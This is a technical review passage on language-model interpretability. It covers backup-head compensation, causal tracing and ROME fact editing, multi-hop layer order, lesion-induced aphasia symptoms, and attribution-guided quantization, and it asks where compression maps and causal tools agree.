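Compensation also makes comparisons between maps from models of different sizes unreliable. The same deficit of 0.5 logits caused no harm in the 410M Pythia model but 0.38 logits of harm in the 12B model. A map based on the output would suggest that only the larger model used its retrieval heads, although both did. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) found that the damage from quantization depends on the learning rate and other training settings, so even models of the same size may differ.

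### Holding the responding components fixed

Experimenters can reduce compensation by preventing other components from responding. Gupta and colleagues saved the outputs of the backup and copy-suppression heads from an undamaged run. They then damaged the retrieval heads and put the saved outputs back at the position where the model gives its answer, letting later computation run normally. The table shows the harm in logits for the same deficits of about 0.8 as before.

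| Model | Normal response | Backup heads held fixed | Backup and copy-suppression heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1B | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

Damage that had seemed harmless in the 410M model caused 0.73 logits of harm when both groups were held fixed, close to the deficit of 0.80. The larger models had useful backups too. In the 12B model, holding the backup heads fixed added 0.30 logits of harm, although the net response of its attention heads had been only 0.07. Some heads' responses may have made the answer worse, cancelling much of the useful response.

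Holding heads fixed does not perfectly separate the direct damage from the network's response to it. In the 2.8B model, the harm with both the backup and copy-suppression heads held fixed was twice the deficit, so it cannot be the direct damage alone. The 1B model had one main backup head, and holding it fixed added only 0.10 logits of harm. Holding the copy-suppression heads fixed as well added another 0.94, although they had no useful role in the earlier accounting. They had probably compensated for the missing backup response, so an experimenter who holds only one group fixed can still miss much of the damage.

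This method also takes more runs. Mapping the 224 large matrices of a 32-layer model normally takes 225 runs over the test prompts, one with the model undamaged and one for each damaged matrix. Gupta and colleagues' approach would add 225 runs on separate prompts to choose which components to hold fixed, then 224 to repeat each test with those components fixed, for a total of 674. Repeating the tests with less responsive components fixed, as a control, would bring the total to 898.

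Gong and colleagues search for the backups to a known group of heads. They ablate every other head twice, once with the known group present and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the group is missing. For n candidate heads, this takes 2n + 2 runs. In GPT-2 small, a known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Testing the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU. But the experimenter has to know the main group in advance. Across 12 further tests, the ranking also agreed only weakly with how much each head compensated (an average correlation of 0.12).

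All of these experiments measure a prediction at a fixed position, which makes it easy to match the damaged run with the undamaged one. In a long GSM8K solution, the damaged model may soon write different text, and the saved outputs would then no longer match the words. An experimenter could give both versions the same solution and measure the probability of each token, but this would not show whether the damaged model could produce the solution on its own.

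## Whether compression and causal tools point to the same places

A map of the matrices most sensitive to rounding would be more convincing if a causal tool, such as activation patching, picked out the same places. This check is useful only if the causal tool gives stable results. Causal tracing, the best-known tool for locating facts, gives fairly clear results when averaged over many facts, but is much less precise for any single fact.

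### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs a model on the same prompt three times. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model answer wrongly. In the third, the experimenter keeps the noise but restores one activation, at one layer and token, to its value from the first run:

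indirect effect = P(Seattle, one activation restored) − P(Seattle, noisy subject)

This is a form of denoising, so it tests whether an activation is sufficient, not whether it is necessary.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 of those points, at layer 15 of 48. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt. They also suggested that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

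### Editing a fact away from where it traces

To test this account, Meng and colleagues changed facts by editing a single down projection W, a method they called ROME. They treat the matrix as a memory that turns a key vector k, which represents the subject, into a value vector v, which represents what the model recalls about it. They first search for a v that makes the model give the new answer, and then change the matrix:

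W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits the edit's effect on other subjects. After these edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard test.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether such edits work best in the layers that tracing picks out. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually make their changes. They then edited each fact in nine layers. In layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.

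A ceiling effect could explain part of this result. ROME achieved an average of 99% of the possible improvement in layer 6 and more than 96% in every other layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, which left more room for variation. After they accounted for the choice of layer, the tracing results never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in success.

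An edit can work without replacing the stored fact, because a strong new value can override what other layers add to the residual stream. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 XL. Before the edit, the logit lens first showed signs of South Africa as Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 39. After a ROME edit in layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. Tracing had pointed to layer 7 rather than layer 17, and an edit in layer 7 gave similar results.

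Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe a case where the best possible edits at random locations changed a model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. They conclude that changing a behaviour by editing one location is little or no evidence that the behaviour is located there. The same caution applies to some repairs of compressed models. Nguyen and colleagues got pruned models to finish more answers by adding a vector to the residual stream, but the vector could have helped even if pruning had done its damage elsewhere.

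Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer. Rounding a matrix tests whether an untargeted change to its weights destroys the answer. The three methods could therefore point to different layers without any of them being wrong.

### One fact, three layers

Causal tracing can also disagree with itself. Benz and colleagues traced the same fact in GPT-2 XL with different wordings:

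| Prompt | Layer with the strongest effect |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

For the Space Needle, the effect peaked at layer 14 with two wordings and at layer 18 with another. These are a few examples chosen to demonstrate software, and Benz and colleagues note that the results still tended to fall in a similar region. If several neighbouring layers have almost equal effects, a small change in wording could easily move the peak. Researchers also tend to restore several adjacent layers at once (Hase and colleagues used five), which makes the location even less precise.

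Tracing can support the claim that a fact is stored somewhere in the middle third of a network, but it gives little support for naming a single layer. If rounding the weights in layer 14 did the most damage to the model's recall of a fact, and tracing placed that fact in layer 18, the mismatch would be very weak evidence that the two methods disagree.

### The order of steps in multi-hop questions

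A simple theory of how a model answers questions that combine several facts is that it works out the steps in order, in successive layers. If so, damaging an early layer should impair the first step, and damaging a later layer should impair the second. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this theory in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using questions with two to four steps that GPT-J and Llama-3-8B answered correctly. They copied the residual stream from one token and layer into an unrelated prompt, let the model continue, and checked whether it named the final answer or an intermediate one. The table shows the average layer at which each answer first appeared.

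| Model and question | First intermediate answer, at the subject | Final answer, at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, two steps | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama, three steps | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama, four steps | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J, four steps | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On four-step questions, Llama's final answer appeared in an earlier layer than its first intermediate answer, which contradicts the simple theory. GPT-J did not show this reversal, at least in these unfiltered results, and text generated from such early layers is noisy.

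To test whether the models use these early answers, Liu and colleagues took activations from a run with a noisy subject and put them into a normal run. In GPT-J, replacing activations in shallow layers near the end of the prompt lowered the probability of the correct answer more than replacing them at the subject. In Llama, replacing them near the end had much less effect than replacing them at the subject. The early answers therefore seem to matter less in Llama, where they appear earliest.

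Given these experiments, it is not safe to assume that each step has its own layer, although how the models combine facts remains unresolved. Even if rounding one layer badly damaged multi-hop answers, that would not show which step had failed.

### Lesions and the symptoms they cause

Researchers imitate aphasia in language models by damaging weights or heads, much as compression does, but they examine what kinds of errors a model makes instead of just counting them. Roll and colleagues found that damage to feed-forward matrices made unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic more common, while damage to attention matrices caused relatively more problems with fluency and word forms. These differences were small. For example, unclear meaning was only 2.2 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage than after damage in general.

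The symptoms also varied with depth. Missing function words and overly simple sentences peaked when Roll and colleagues damaged the earliest layers, while false starts and halting speech peaked when they damaged layers about 60% of the way through the model. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. This agrees better with the experiments that removed whole layers from Llama models than with those that rounded the layers' weights, which found the last layer to be the most sensitive.

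Model size also matters. In a model with 7 billion weights, much larger than the others, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. The contrast between attention and feed-forward damage reappeared only when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once. Testing a larger model one layer at a time could therefore show no effects even if its layers differ in function.

### Choosing heads by the answer they produce

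*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* instead started its search for heads from a symptom. The main targets were Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these from healthy speech, milder aphasia and machine gibberish.

For each model and task, they ranked the heads by how much removing each one raised the answer's score for the target. They removed heads in that order until the score passed 50%, then put back every head whose removal wasn't needed to keep it above 50%. This worked in 54 of 66 cases across 11 models.

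The sets of heads did not separate the two types of aphasia well. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke sets shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set. Across all pairs, the overlap was about three times what would be expected by chance. On new prompts, the intended type appeared in only 1 of 184 scored answers. The lesions still damaged language in general, lowering the median number of correct answers to 15 short questions from 8.5 to 4.

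Much of this is probably because the search chose the heads using the same answer that it then counted as a success. In Llama-2-13B-chat, one lesion contained 101 of the model's 1,600 heads. The number of possible sets of that size is vast, and the search needed only one that pushed a single answer over the threshold. Putting back the unnecessary heads then left each lesion only just able to produce its symptom.

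Activation patching confirmed how delicate these lesions were. In the median lesion, restoring any one of 83% of the heads while the model read the prompt removed the symptom. But the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as gibberish and only 13% as healthy speech. If the lesion had switched off a distinct language function, restoring one of its heads should have brought the speech closer to normal more often.

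A second method in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* carried over to new prompts much better than lesioning heads. The researchers averaged a model's activations on transcripts from patients, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to the residual stream of an intact model. The intended type appeared in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for the lesions of the same models. This doesn't prove that activations are a better place to intervene than heads, because the activation method also used more data. The researchers computed each difference from dozens or hundreds of transcripts and used a single answer only to choose the layer and strength, whereas they chose each set of heads entirely on one answer.

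In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) chose which components to damage without using the test they later gave the models. They trained copies of two models on transcripts from patients with each of two types of aphasia, and ranked the components by the size of their weights times their gradients during that training. They then overwrote the top 2% with random values and gave the models questions from a clinical aphasia test. This lowered scores more than overwriting the same number of randomly chosen components. In an ordinary model, damage aimed at either type of aphasia lowered scores to similar levels, but in a mixture-of-experts model, damage aimed at Wernicke's aphasia lowered them faster.

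They interpret the second result as evidence that experts separate language functions better. However, the test combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one score, so the faster decline could mean only that those experts matter more in general. Random components are also a weak control, because components with large gradients on patients' transcripts may be important for any speech. Comparing against components chosen in the same way from healthy speakers' transcripts would help to rule this out.

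### Protecting the weights that attribution selects

If attribution and compression agree, weights with high attribution scores should be the ones most worth protecting from rounding. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, tested this by scoring every weight w on examples of a task:

score = |w| · |∂L/∂w| · |w_rounded − w|

The last two factors are attribution patching applied to a weight, with rounding as the patch. Because the predicted rounding error is only an estimate, these factors alone could overlook an important weight that seems close to a grid value. Multiplying by |w| favours weights whose removal would matter. Xiao and colleagues kept about 0.35% of the weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest with GPTQ. They compared this method with SliM-LLM, which gives more bits to groups of weights that matter for their own layer's output. The table shows accuracy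 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 73.5% on GSM8K and 66.5% on MMLU before compression.

| Method | GSM8K, 2 bits | GSM8K, 3 bits | MMLU, 2 bits | MMLU, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 2.9% | 52.0% | 26.8% | 56.3% |
| SliM-LLM | 20.1% | 66.2% | 34.8% | 62.0% |
| Weights protected by attribution | 36.1% | 67.1% | 49.2% | 63.3% |

The gains at 2 bits are large. At 3 bits, the lead over SliM-LLM on GSM8K is smaller than the variation between runs.

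Xiao and colleagues also compared scoring rules within the same method. On MMLU at 2 bits, protecting the largest weights gave 33.0%, and protecting those with the largest absolute gradients gave 42.7%. Multiplying the gradient by the predicted rounding error, which resembles attribution patching, gave 47.8%. Multiplying it by the weight itself, which estimates the effect of deleting the weight, gave 47.9%. Gradients therefore helped to find weights worth protecting, but the score resembling attribution patching did no better than the deletion estimate.

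The method also seems to find different weights for different subjects. On humanities questions at 2 bits, accuracy was 48.0% when Xiao and colleagues chose the weights using other humanities questions, 37.6% when they used science questions, and 31.2% when they used Wikipedia text. But in each case they also calibrated GPTQ with the same text, which can affect accuracy by itself. At 3 bits, switching from Wikipedia to humanities questions raised accuracy by 9.5 points for plain GPTQ, which protects no weights, and by only 3.8 points for the full method. Choosing the weights with one text and calibrating with another would separate the two effects.

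This is good evidence that attribution can guide compression, but it is little evidence of where a model keeps particular abilities. Xiao and colleagues did not report which layers contained the protected weights, or whether the weights chosen for GSM8K overlapped with those chosen for MMLU.

### Why the two kinds of tool can disagree

| | Compressing weights | Patching activations |
|---|---|---|
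| What changes | The weights, for every prompt and token | Activations in one run, often at a single token |
| Usual unit | A matrix, head or layer | The output of a head, MLP or layer at one position |
| Control condition | Equal error in other components | An activation from a closely matched prompt or an undamaged model |
| Cost | One pass over the test prompts per component | One run per activation and prompt, or three runs for a rough estimate of all of them |
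| Selectivity | Low, because all the functions of the weights suffer | Higher, because only the difference between the two runs changes |
| Typical error | A component looks specialised because it rounds badly or serves every task | A component looks unimportant because it has a backup or does the same thing in both runs |

Compression and causal tools should sometimes disagree. The massive activation at the first token is nearly the same in every prompt, so patching it from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt would change almost nothing, even though damaging the weights that produce it can ruin the model. A component that is very sensitive to compression but has no effect when patched between prompts may therefore do something necessary for all the prompts.

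The tools also suit different tasks. A model with a rounded matrix can write a whole GSM8K solution, but patching is hard to apply to long answers. This may be one reason why few studies compare them directly on reasoning. For example, Liu and colleagues tested multi-hop facts in Llama-3-8B, while *Beyond Activation Alignment* tested mathematics in the same model, so their layers are not comparable.

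### Agreement by target

Results from compression and causal tools agree most clearly on massive activations, which support almost everything a model does. For reasoning, rare facts and safety behaviour, the evidence is partial or negative and usually comes from a single model.

| Target | Where compression points | Where causal tools point | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The last layer's up projection in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with layer 1's almost as sensitive; shallow and middle layers when researchers removed whole layers | Attribution scores in the same model rank the last layer's up projection highest and layer 1's lowest among up projections | Partly. Attribution predicted one sensitive matrix and missed the other, and Zhang and colleagues did not check the scores with real patches. |
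| Facts | The first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where extra precision recovered most of the facts lost at 4 bits | Early layers at the subject's last token in the 4-bit version of the same model; middle-layer MLPs at that token in GPT-2 XL | Roughly, on depth in Llama. None of these studies compared rounding with causal tracing in GPT-2 XL. |
| Safety | No consistent place | A refusal direction in the residual stream of many chat models; 30 components in LLaVA-v1.6-13B | Not in LLaVA, where pruning those 30 components did no more harm than pruning random ones. None of these studies compared a map of sensitive matrices with the components that write to the refusal direction. |
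| Attention sinks | A few weights in early layers, including one in the second layer's down projection in Llama-2-7B | Massive activations that begin in the same layer and channel of Llama-2-7B | Yes, for the source of the massive activations. Sinks also have other causes, which differ between architectures. |
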